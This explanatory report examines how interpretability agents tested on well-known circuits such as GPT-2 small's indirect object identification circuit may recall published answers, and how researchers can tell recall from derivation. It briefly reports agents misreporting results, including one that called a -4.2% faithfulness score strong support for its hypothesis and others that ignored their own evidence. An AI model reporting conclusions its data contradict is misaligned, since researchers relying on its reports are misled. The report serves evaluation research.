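# Data leakage and recall of published results when AI systems are tested on well-known circuits

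## Circuits, published component roles and how agents are graded on them

Data leakage occurs when the answers to a test reach the AI system being tested. With language models, this usually happens through the training data, which covers a large share of the public internet and may include the answers. The problem has recently appeared in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how the parts inside a neural network produce its outputs. Researchers there have begun to give some of this work to interpretability agents, which are language models that choose and run experiments on another model in order to explain it. The researchers often evaluate an agent's explanations by comparing them with explanations that human researchers published years earlier. Those published explanations may also be in the training data of the agent's backbone, the language model that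 drives it.

### Components and circuits

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At every token position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token. Layer by layer, the model's components read from this stream and add their results to it. The model then predicts the next token from the stream at the last position.

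The components are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it distributes a total weight of 1 over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a transformed copy of the information at those positions, scaled by the weights, to the current position's stream. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with high weight. An MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, the model used for most of the famous results, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads, and 12 MLP layers. Researchers label each head by layer and index, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

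A circuit is a subset of a network's components that together carry out one behaviour. Finding a circuit and understanding it are separate tasks, and much of this report depends on that distinction.

Circuit localization means finding which components belong. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, describes the standard workflow. The researcher picks a behaviour, collects prompts that elicit it and fixes a metric for how strongly the model shows it. Next comes a choice of what counts as a part, for instance heads and MLP layers, which turns the model into a graph of parts and connections (about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small). Then the pruning starts. The tool for this is activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input and measures how the model's prediction changes. If patching a connection away makes no difference, it goes. What remains at the end should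 be faithful, meaning that it predicts nearly the same next token as the whole model. Khadka scores this as

$$f = 1 - \frac{KL}{KL_{\text{cut}}}$$

where $KL$ measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities diverge from the full model's, and $KL_{\text{cut}}$ is the same quantity with every connection cut. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is what an empty circuit gets.

All of this yields a list of components and connections, but doesn't explain what each component does. Circuit explanation is the next step, describing each component's role in words once the circuit has been localized. Programs now do much of the localizing, but explanation is still mostly manual, as Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* Researchers would now like agents to do the explaining.

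### The circuit for indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained the best-known circuit, which is in GPT-2 small, head by head. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A simple procedure solves the task by collecting the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

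The heads do roughly this, but less directly. At "went", the token after the first "John", the previous token heads store information about the "John" just before it. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the stream. The induction heads, also active at the second "John", get the same information by matching this name to what the previous token heads stored at "went". At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") attend to the second "John", read the signal that this name is a repeat, and pass it to the name mover heads, which copy whatever name they attend to. Without the signal, the name mover heads might attend to either name, but the signal directs their attention away from "John", so they copy "Mary".

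| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Carry information about the first "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal where it is |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and give the same signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
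| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | Attend as the name movers do, but lower the score of the name |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Stand in when experimenters disable the regular name movers |

An agent that earns credit for "name mover" is supposed to have done something similar to the work behind that line of the table. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced what each head sends directly to the output with what it sends on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and found that doing this to heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name. They then found that these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. Finally, to test whether the heads copy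 names in general, they simulated each head attending perfectly to a single name and counted how often that name was among the top five predictions. This happened more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues grouped the eight with the largest effect into a separate class, the backup heads, although their behaviour is mixed (four act much like name movers, and one attends to the second "John").

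That makes 26 heads in seven classes. The agent test described below uses 18 heads in six classes because it leaves out the eight backup heads. Leaving them out makes the test easier to run and probably easier to pass. Backup heads show their role only after other heads are disabled, so an agent that studies one head at a time would have trouble finding it.

Wang and colleagues tested their explanation for faithfulness, minimality and completeness. For faithfulness, they ran the circuit with everything else knocked out, and it kept 87% of the full model's performance. For minimality, they checked whether every head in the circuit matters, and every head did, though some only slightly. For completeness, they checked whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. A deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ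 by up to 87% of the original effect. Some labels are also less clear-cut than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues call 0.10 a "fuzzy" duplicate token head and 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" induction heads, because their attention is spread out.

Despite this, the IOI circuit is still well regarded. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, call IOI the canonical interpretability benchmark for GPT-2 small. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests a different circuit against the same three criteria. The task is also common in localization research, and the benchmark used in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) includes IOI for all four of its models. IOI is therefore an obvious choice for testing agents on circuit explanation.

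### The agent and its six tasks

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent to explain circuits and tested it on IOI and five other published analyses.

| Task | What the model must do | Model | Circuit | Role groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Complete "…John gave a drink to" with "Mary" | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
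| Greater-than | Complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32 | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | Complete "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" with "O" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | Name the colour of one object from a list just given | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Say which object is in Box F, after a list of boxes and contents | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

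A role group is a set of components to which the original researchers gave the same role, such as the three name movers. (The 64 in the last row counts entries in the published groups. Two heads appear in more than one group, so there are 61 different heads.)

The system receives 20 prompts for the task and a list of the components in the circuit, and must say what each component does. Localization is not tested, since the components are given. A research agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 studies them one at a time. It is told the component and token position, and starts with ready-made measurements on ten of the prompts. In each round, the agent analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that would fit them, and requests new experiments, giving a reason for each. It may write its own prompts. The agent decides when to stop experimenting, then writes a final hypothesis that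 briefly describes the component's role and gives the main evidence for it.

Its experiments draw on these tools:

- The logit lens converts a component's output directly into next-token probabilities, as if the model had to answer from that output alone. In symbols, $p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h))$, where $h$ is the output, $\text{LN}$ the model's final normalization step and $W_U$ the matrix that turns internal states into scores for each word.
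- Activation patching works as described above, on pairs of prompts that the agent can write itself.
- Attention patterns show how much weight a head puts on each earlier token.
- A small helper numbers the tokens of a prompt, so that the agent can aim the other tools at the right position.

The instructions require the agent to use patching and to base its conclusions only on experimental results, but the scoring does not check whether the agent followed these instructions.

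Haklay and colleagues print part of a run on head 9.9, one of the three name movers. The opening measurements already show most of the head's behaviour. When Gregory is the giver and Joseph the other person, the head puts 0.81 of its attention on "Joseph", and the logit lens shows it promoting that name strongly. The agent offers five hypotheses, including that the head finds recipients after verbs of giving, that it finds whichever person is not acting, whatever the verb, and that it favours names early in the sentence. It tests them by using "Sarah talked to" in place of a giving verb, swapping the order of the names, adding a third person and patching the head. It concludes that 9.9 is a mechanism for "human recipient identification" which attends to the person who is not acting and promotes that name, and that it does not work for companies. It also reports that disabling the head lowers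 the probability of the right answer by 0.08 to 0.16. The agent's description is recognizably the published role in other words, but it also has the head choose the name, whereas Wang and colleagues describe a head that copies whatever name it attends to and attribute the choice to the S-inhibition heads upstream.

After every component has a description, Claude Opus 4.1 groups the components at each token position into clusters by apparent function and describes each cluster. It runs no new experiments at this stage.

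Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a much simpler system, the one-shot baseline. Both use Claude as their backbone and see results from the same kinds of measurement, but the baseline's results are fixed in advance. They cover ten of the prompts, with patching done on ten randomly chosen counterfactual prompts. Claude reads all the results at once and writes its description, and it can't run follow-up experiments.

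### Grading the answers

GPT-5 does most of the grading as the judge, meaning the language model that scores an agent's explanation against the reference. It receives one explanation and the published descriptions of all the role groups in the circuit, and must pick the description that fits best. It may pick the same description for several explanations.

Six of the IOI heads are enough to show how the three scores differ: the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the negative name mover 10.7, and the previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11.

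*Component functionality accuracy* is the share of individual descriptions that the judge matches to the right role group. Suppose the judge correctly matches the descriptions of the three name movers and 2.2, but the agent describes 10.7 like a name mover and 4.11 like an induction head. The score is then 4 out of 6, or 0.67.

*Cluster functionality accuracy* grades the descriptions of the clusters. Each component inherits the role group that the judge picked for its cluster. The score is the share of components that come out right in each cluster, averaged over the clusters:

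$$\frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_m}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of clusters the agent made, $a_1$ is the share of components in the first cluster whose inherited role group matches their published one, $a_2$ is the same share for the second cluster, and so on. Suppose the agent puts 10.7 in one cluster with the three name movers and puts 2.2 and 4.11 in another, and the judge reads the two descriptions as "name mover" and "previous token". Three of four components are right in the first cluster and two of two in the second. The average is 0.875, because clusters are weighted equally regardless of size.

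*Component assignment accuracy* uses neither the descriptions nor the judge. It pairs the agent's clusters one to one with the published groups, choosing the pairing that makes the most components agree, and reports the share that agree. For the same two clusters, the score is 5 out of 6, or 0.83. If the agent had described the name movers as duplicate detectors, this score would stay at 0.83, while cluster functionality accuracy would fall to 0.5.

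The meaning of these scores depends on the circuit, because the judge in effect answers a multiple-choice question. A random pick is right one time in seven when there are seven role groups, and half the time when there are two. The greater-than circuit is easier still, because one of its two groups contains the four MLP layers and the other contains the eight heads. Anyone who can tell an MLP layer from a head can sort them perfectly without an experiment. In entity tracking, 40 of the 64 entries belong to a single group, the heads that fetch the object from the right box, so a system that gave this role to every head would score 63% on component functionality. A high score on one of these circuits is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on IOI, at least as far as chance is concerned.

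Haklay and colleagues analysed every component three times, clustered each set of results five times, and averaged over the runs. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in all, typically about 14 per component over four or five rounds. The agent and the one-shot baseline both came fairly close to the published analyses, but neither matched them consistently. Surprisingly, the agent's follow-up experiments gave it no clear overall gain in score over the baseline.

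Haklay and colleagues attribute this partly to the grading. They argue that the agent tests its hypotheses on new kinds of sentences, and that a score based only on the final description gives it no credit for doing so. This is a fair criticism of the metric, but it doesn't show whether the extra testing made the descriptions more accurate. The fixed measurements may be enough for circuits this clean, since the opening data on head 9.9 were almost enough to give the answer. Possibly, much of the answer also came from the backbone model that both systems share.

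### Why use a published analysis at all

Replication-based evaluation scores an agent by how well its explanations match a published human analysis. Explanations are otherwise hard to grade because they are free text, two good ones may differ in wording and level of detail, and nobody has the true answer for a network that learned its own algorithm. Experts can check each explanation by hand, but this is slow. In *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed complete pieces of interpretability research, some produced by agents and some by people, and each review took 2.2 hours on average. Tan (2025) argued in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field's bottleneck had already moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produce. With a published analysis, experts have already done the work, and a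 judge can compare the agent's explanation with theirs in seconds. Researchers in machine learning engineering and astrophysics also grade agents by replication.

The method has weaknesses unrelated to leakage, such as published roles that are open to dispute. Whether leakage is a problem depends on the system being tested. Khadka also uses published circuits as an answer key, but for localization, and the system under test is a small network trained to prune GPT-2 small. On behaviours absent from its training, the network recovered all seven published components for choosing gendered pronouns and seven of the eight for acronyms. It was not trained on papers, and its inputs are things like layer numbers and importance scores, so it cannot have recalled the published heads.

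The paper on the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit has been public since November 2022, and later papers have repeated its findings many times. Claude Opus 4.1 can recite much of the circuit from memory when asked directly. Bai and colleagues, who set agents to replicate established interpretability papers, warn that an agent may fall back on memorized conclusions. Khan and colleagues dropped both IOI tasks from their benchmark because of this risk.

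Researchers test agents on known circuits in the hope that an agent which does well on them will also do well on circuits that no one has explained, where it will have no published answer to remember. An agent's score on IOI is some evidence of how it will do on new circuits if it got the score by running experiments, but very little if it relied on memory, and its final description may read the same either way. Picking a better answer key does not obviously help, because the analyses that researchers trust most as references have been checked, taught and cited for years, which also makes them the ones a language model is most likely to have read.

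## Recall, informed guessing and derivation told apart

An agent that calls head 9.9 a name mover may have remembered the role, guessed it or worked it out. All three can produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires checking what the answer depends on.

Recall means producing a published finding from what the backbone learned in training, so the answer depends on the published text. If Wang and colleagues had reported a different role for head 9.9, an agent relying on recall would have given that role instead, regardless of its own experimental results.

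Informed guessing means inferring a component's plausible role from the task and general knowledge, without evidence about the component itself. To finish "John gave a drink to", a model has to get a name to the last position somehow, so "copies a name" is a reasonable guess for a late attention head. Someone who had never heard of the IOI circuit could make that guess, and would make a different one for a different task.

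Derivation means reaching a role from experimental results on the component, so that different results would have changed the answer.

| Route | The answer depends on | What would change it | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Published text about this circuit | Training data with other roles in it, or none | Different experimental results |
| Informed guessing | The task and general knowledge | A different task | Different results, or no published analysis |
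| Derivation | Results on the component | Different results | No published analysis |

Khan and colleagues report clear cases of guessing when they ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 small circuits from their benchmark. On 4 of the circuits, it inferred the task from the input-output examples without loading the model it had to study.

Recall and guessing can be hard to tell apart, because general knowledge also comes from training. The published roles for the coloured-objects circuit include mover heads and duplicate token heads, much like those in the IOI circuit. An agent is recalling these roles if it proposes them because it read the coloured-objects paper, but guessing if it proposes them because it knows the IOI circuit, since it would then give the same answer even if nobody had ever analysed the coloured-objects circuit.

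### Testing what an answer depends on

Retraining a backbone without the IOI paper would be very expensive, but changing the experimental results is easy. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) similarly changed the data given to agents that answer multiple-choice questions from biological datasets. One question asks which of four genes marks endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in a tendon, and the right answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from one copy of the data. In another copy, they swapped its values with those of PAX7, one of the other options, so that the data pointed to PAX7.

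All 16 runs chose PECAM1 on the original data. Only 3 reported that the deletion left the question undecidable and then switched to PAX7 after the swap, as an agent that derives its answers should. Another 2 switched after the swap but did not call the question undecidable after the deletion, probably because they could rule out the other three genes. The remaining 11 answered PECAM1 every time. Zhang and Li call this pattern recall, but agents guessing from general biology could give the same answers.

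A similar test would work on head 9.9. Whenever the agent requests a measurement of head 9.9, the experimenters could run it on head 10.7 and label the output 9.9. Head 10.7 attends to the same name but lowers that name's score, so an agent that derives its answer should now describe a negative name mover. An agent that recalls or guesses would still describe a name mover. To separate recall from guessing, the experimenters could hide the head's index and the name of the model. Without them, the agent can't recall the paper's description of this head, though it might still remember the list of roles and guess among them.

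Reading the transcript of one ordinary run is not enough to establish that an agent derived its answer, and Zhang and Li give a short proof of this. For any run, there are two possible agents that would produce exactly the same experiments and final answer, but only one of them would have changed its answer if the results had been different. A grader who sees only that run must give both agents the same mark. In practice, a single run can still rule derivation out if the agent ran no experiments, as happened with Claude Code in those 4 cases.

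A test that reverses the published results also has to change the answer key. Zhang and Li deliberately kept the old key to see how graders would respond. A run that followed the reversed data then had only about a one-in-nine chance of outscoring a run that ignored them, and language model judges did no better than the benchmark's own scoring rule.

### Other ways for the answer key to leak

An agent with web access can find the paper during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades such leaks by severity, from search results that expose a benchmark's name to pages that contain both the question and the answer. Haklay and colleagues prevented this by running Claude without retrieval.

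Prompts, tool documentation and data files can also reveal part of the answer. One of Zhang and Li's agents discovered a swap from a file name left in the header of a compressed file. In Haklay and colleagues' system, the tool documentation looks harmless, since its examples are mostly about capital cities, but the prompt tells the agent which token position to study, and the system then clusters the heads at each position separately. In the IOI circuit, only previous token heads work at "went", so the system can't group 2.2 and 4.11 with heads of any other kind. A system that ran no experiments and just made one cluster for each published position would get clusters of 2, 7 and 9 heads. The best pairing of these clusters with the published head types matches the 2 previous token heads, 4 induction heads and 4 S-inhibition heads, for a component assignment accuracy of 10 out of 18, or 0.56.

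Khan and colleagues guard against one kind of hint by withholding their list of possible role tags until the agent has finished testing its hypotheses.

Published results can also leak in through the judge, though this is less obvious. GPT-5, which graded Haklay and colleagues' agent, also recalls parts of the IOI circuit. The agent's closing summary for head 9.9 begins with the words "Layer 9, Head 9". If those words are in the judge's input, GPT-5 could pick "name mover" from memory, however vague the rest of the description is.

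A judge's own knowledge can also lead it to ignore the answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and had judges grade against the replacements. With randomly chosen replacements on a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it kept relying on its own knowledge. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so this is probably a small problem for the scores in Haklay and colleagues' study.

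### Hard cases

Suppose an agent remembers that head 9.9 is a name mover and then patches the head to check. This counts as derivation if a bad result would have made the agent drop that claim, so it matters how demanding the check is. In the run on head 9.9, disabling the head made the correct name less likely. That fits a name mover, but disabling an S-inhibition head should have the same effect, since the name movers depend on its signal. A better check would look for something that only a name mover does, such as copying whichever name it attends to.

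Agents may not check hard enough. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) examined transcripts from agents working in eight scientific domains. In 68% of them the agent ignored evidence it had gathered, and it revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26%. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, so newer models may do better. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tracked an agent's confidence in each hypothesis before and after testing. The results could mean either that the agent was confident only in hypotheses that deserved it, or that it didn't test those hypotheses rigorously enough to overturn them.

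Even with a demanding check, the agent has shown only part of the skill, because it never had to come up with the hypothesis. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that more than half of web search agents' queries pursued ideas from the model's own reasoning, not leads from earlier results. When the experimenters removed every document that supported the right answer, accuracy averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models with no search tool, so the agents often lost answers they could have given from memory. A test that only removed evidence would make these agents look evidence-driven, although many of their ideas came from memory. Reversing the evidence is a stronger test than removing it, but neither test shows where a hypothesis came from.

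The IOI task on Pythia-160M raises a different problem, because an agent may carry over the roles it knows from GPT-2 small. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so an index has no shared meaning across two separately trained models. Four indices happen to appear in both published circuits:

| Head | Role in GPT-2 small | Role in Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Previous token | Induction |
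| 7.9 | S-inhibition | S-inhibition |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | Name mover |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | Name mover |

An agent that labelled Pythia's 14 heads by looking up their indices in the GPT-2 small table would get 1 right. This is still recall, but of another model's results, and the mistakes would show it. For example, an agent that calls Pythia's head 10.7 a negative name mover has quite likely remembered GPT-2 small. The roles carry over much better than the indices, since 12 of the 14 heads have a role that also exists in GPT-2 small. Using the list of roles to narrow down the options is informed guessing, and it could help a lot.

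An agent's wording is weak evidence of whether it recalled a published role or derived it. A language model can paraphrase what it remembers, and an agent that derived the role might well call the head a "name mover" because that is now the usual term. The content of the answer is more useful evidence. The agent studying head 9.9 reported that, with several candidates, the head prefers the first person mentioned who isn't acting. If a detail like this isn't in the literature, the agent can't have recalled it, though it may have made it up. Even if the agent derived that detail, the rest of its description could still come from memory.

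Finally, if a human researcher has already read the paper and writes "name mover" beside 9.9 without looking at any data, that is recall by the same definition. She has done nothing wrong by knowing the answer, but her score on IOI would not show whether she can analyse a new circuit, so recall is a fault in the test more than in the agent. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a language model tested on a benchmark from its training data to a student who received the exam questions in advance.

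### What a score is taken to show

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), which includes a checklist for benchmark designers, asks them to justify the link between their score and the ability it is meant to measure. For circuit explanation, the argument that recall breaks this link has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People use scores on known circuits to forecast how well an agent will explain circuits that nobody has studied.
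2. Nobody has published roles for those circuits, so the agent can't recall them.
3. Some of the agent's correct answers on known circuits depend on recall.
4. Therefore the score overstates how well the agent will do on new circuits.

A new circuit may still contain familiar kinds of attention heads, so informed guessing would still work to some extent. It therefore distorts forecasts of performance on new circuits less than recall does. How much recall contributes to results on known circuits has to be measured, and it probably differs from circuit to circuit.

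The conclusion needs one more premise, which is that the agent could not have derived all the answers it recalled. Suppose an agent correctly recalls a share $r$ of the components, and would explain a share $q$ of them correctly without recall. If the recalled components are no easier or harder than the others, its score is

$$s = r + (1 - r)\,q$$

and the score overstates its ability by $s - q = r(1 - q)$. With $r = 0.4$ and $q = 0.5$, the agent scores 0.7 and the overstatement is 0.2. With $q = 1$ there is no overstatement, however much the agent recalls. The score just isn't good evidence of ability, because an agent with a much lower $q$ could score nearly as well.

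In Zhang and Li's tests, agents built on Claude models answered 18 questions with 95% accuracy when given the data and 83% when given none. Only 41% of their answers were both correct and responsive to changes in the evidence. For ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, roughly chance level, but accuracy with data barely changed. The agents could evidently get the answers from the data when they had to, so prior knowledge had hardly inflated their score with data on these questions.

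When the results pointed to a new answer, however, agents followed the data in 93% of runs with the codes, compared with 58% when they could see the gene names. So prior knowledge can stop an agent from following evidence that it is able to analyse. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) similarly suggests that scientific knowledge from training speeds up an agent's search when it is right but can misdirect the agent when it is wrong. An agent might therefore do worse than $q$ predicts on a new circuit that looks like IOI but works differently.

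Recall matters less when scores are used only to rank agents that all recall about equally. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares performance on original and reworded questions and states its result in its title. In Zhang and Li's study, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate of six agents but had the highest share of answers that were both correct and responsive to evidence. Six agents are too few to support a strong conclusion.

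Good researchers use the literature, so it seems right that an agent shouldn't lose credit for knowing it. Zhang and Li's measure doesn't penalize prior knowledge as long as the answer still changes when the evidence does. But this argument supports only the claim that the agent is useful on circuits people have already studied, and a replication score is a poor test of that because anyone can look up the published role of 9.9. A better test would give the agent the paper and check whether it finds something the paper missed or got wrong.

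Haklay and colleagues describe a case like this. The published analysis of Pythia-160M labels head 2.6 a previous token head, but their agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. When they checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. If the agent were scored on replicating the published analysis, doubting the label would count as an error.

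## What models remember about published circuits and what they can guess

An agent can recall a published role only if its backbone model has memorized it. Researchers can check this directly with a closed-book probe, in which they ask the model about a circuit without giving it experimental results, tools or web access. Haklay and colleagues report probes for two of their six tasks, IOI and entity tracking, with very different results.

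### Why famous circuits are easy to memorize

Language models can memorize text after seeing it only a few times. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) trained 19 models of up to 13 billion parameters on 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to have been in their original training data. Orhan then gave each model the first half of a sentence and compared its completion with the real second half. Recall was unreliable after one pass over the sentences, but the best models did very well after two, and most were nearly perfect after three.

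Two of Orhan's other results matter more for circuits. Random word sequences were harder to learn than ordinary sentences, and recall of them was still near chance after two passes. When Orhan continued training one model on news articles, its recall of the original sentences fell steeply within 10 updates and then more slowly, though it could still recite some of them after 100,000.

The pairing of "9.9" with "name mover" is more like the random words than the sentences. Nothing about the number 9.9 suggests copying names, so a model has to learn the pairing by rote, and it would probably not retain the pairing from a single mention early in training. Repetition throughout the training data should help the model both learn the pairing and retain it. This is an inference, since Orhan repeated the sentences back to back and chose training settings that maximized memory.

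Texts about the IOI circuit repeat much of the same material. A tutorial for TransformerLens, the interpretability software library on which Haklay and colleagues built their agent's tools, replicates part of the analysis. It lists heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the largest positive contributors and 10.7 and 11.10 as the largest negative ones, and matches them to the paper's name movers and negative name movers. A course page from Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, describes the circuit's 26 heads in seven classes, and the lab's *Circuit Discovery* page covers the main classes again. ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, has exercises based on the paper, according to *how arena course material gets made*. Introducing *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a recorded discussion with three of the paper's authors, Nanda called the circuit "maybe the third example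 of a well understood circuit in a real model". Teachers and researchers kept returning to it because they had so few examples to choose from.

These retellings repeat the classes and their roles more often than the full list of heads. A model trained on all of them should therefore describe what a name mover does more reliably than it lists the S-inhibition heads. The details also vary a little. For example, one version of Wang and colleagues' own abstract gives 28 heads instead of 26.

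The labels are also short and stable. Everyone who studies GPT-2 small downloads the same trained weights, so "9.9" refers to the same head in every paper, tutorial and notebook. The notation varies (the tutorial uses L9H9), but a language model can easily match the different forms.

Haklay and colleagues have since added to the published answers with an appendix that gives the key for all six tasks, listing every component's index and describing its role. The appendix appeared in March 2026, so it may be in the training data of any model trained on later text.

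### Two models asked about IOI from memory

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 for everything they knew about "the IOI (Indirect Object Identification) circuit". The researchers gave the sentence about Mary and John as an example and asked for all the heads the model knew of, the role of each, and a step-by-step account of how the circuit works. The request did not mention GPT-2 small or the paper that described the circuit, but Claude named GPT-2 small and gave the paper's title and year.

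Haklay and colleagues print one answer from each model but do not score the answers. We made the counts below by comparing the answers with the 18 heads in the paper's answer key.

| Class | Published heads | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | All three, plus 1.4 and 2.2 (wrong) | None |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Both | 0.1 and 0.10 (wrong) |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | All four | 5.8, 6.9 |
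| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | All four | 7.9, plus 7.6 (wrong) |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | All three | 9.6, 9.9 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | None | 10.7 |
| **Correct** | **18** | **16** | **6** |

Claude puts 16 of the 18 heads in the right class. It names 17 different heads, and 17 heads picked at random from GPT-2 small's 144 would include only about two of the 18. If Claude had submitted this list instead of an analysis, and the judge had matched every entry correctly, it would have scored 0.89 on component functionality accuracy without running any experiments.

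The count could reasonably be slightly lower or higher. Claude lists head 2.2 twice, once correctly as a previous token head and once as a duplicate token head, so a strict grader might give it 15. But the printed answer may be cut short, because it stops after the induction heads, without the step-by-step account the researchers had asked for or the closing tag. Claude may have gone on to name the two negative name movers.

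GPT-5's answer is less accurate but also shows clear signs of memory. Besides the six heads in the table, it names 10.10 as a backup name mover, which matches the original paper, although the 18-head key leaves out backup name movers. Nine of the ten heads it names belong to the full 26-head circuit, while ten random heads would include about two. It is less reliable on what the heads do. It calls 0.1 and 0.10 previous token heads, but they are duplicate token heads. It labels 10.7 correctly but says the head pushes down the subject's name, "John", which would help the model, whereas the published head pushes down "Mary". A grader who went by the description would mark 10.7 wrong, lowering GPT-5's score from six to five.

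GPT-5 also credits the work to Anthropic, although most of the authors were at Redwood Research, and mentions TransformerLens tutorials as a source. Three of its six correct heads are among the four that the TransformerLens tutorial singles out. This fits the idea that models best recall what people repeat most, but three heads are not much evidence. By contrast, Claude's printed answer includes nearly everything except the two negative heads that the tutorial features.

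Caution may explain part of the difference between the two models. GPT-5 wrote that it would not list indices it wasn't confident about, so it may have recalled more than it listed. Only one answer from each model is printed, and a second attempt might have gone differently. The probe is good evidence that both models recall the circuit, but it gives only a rough measure of how much they recall.

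Both models came out in the same week of August 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. There seems to be no published closed-book probe of a 2026 model on these circuits. Khan and colleagues used newer backbones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their benchmark leaves out IOI, so their results don't show what these models remember about it. Newer models have had more text about IOI to learn from and probably remember at least as much as Claude Opus 4.1 did. Still, the two August 2025 models differed by ten heads, so anyone testing an agent on IOI should first probe its backbone, which takes a single prompt.

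### Signs of recall in an agent's explanations

Haklay and colleagues warn from their own experience that memorization is easy to miss without a probe. Claude never said during its analyses that it recognized the IOI task, and most of its explanations did not use the IOI paper's terms. They were also surprised that neither the agent nor the one-shot baseline reproduced the published roles perfectly, even though Claude effectively knew them.

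Claude's silence about published papers is the easiest to explain, because the agent's instructions require it to base its conclusions only on experimental results. It therefore has good reason not to mention a paper, even if it remembers one.

Terminology is a poor test for recall. In the one-shot baseline, Claude described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern, but as the agent it called the head a "human recipient identification" mechanism. A search for the paper's vocabulary would flag only the first description.

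The imperfect scores don't rule out recall, because they have several possible explanations. The probe gave Claude the name of the circuit, but the agent's standard instructions, as Haklay and colleagues print them, don't include it. The agent sees a set of sentences and the index of one head, and may not connect them with a list it could recite if asked. It may also make the connection but rely more on its measurements, or describe the head correctly and lose the point because the judge chose the wrong role. A successful probe also doesn't show that the agent used what it could recall. Haklay and colleagues examined that question separately by adding noise to the experimental results.

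A conclusion that contradicts the agent's own data is a more suggestive sign of recall. Bai and colleagues had an agent replicate the IOI analysis, including a test of faithfulness, which measures how much of the full model's performance a circuit keeps. The published circuit scored 87%. The agent's circuit scored -4.2%, meaning that it slightly preferred the wrong name, but the agent still wrote that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have memorized the published conclusion.

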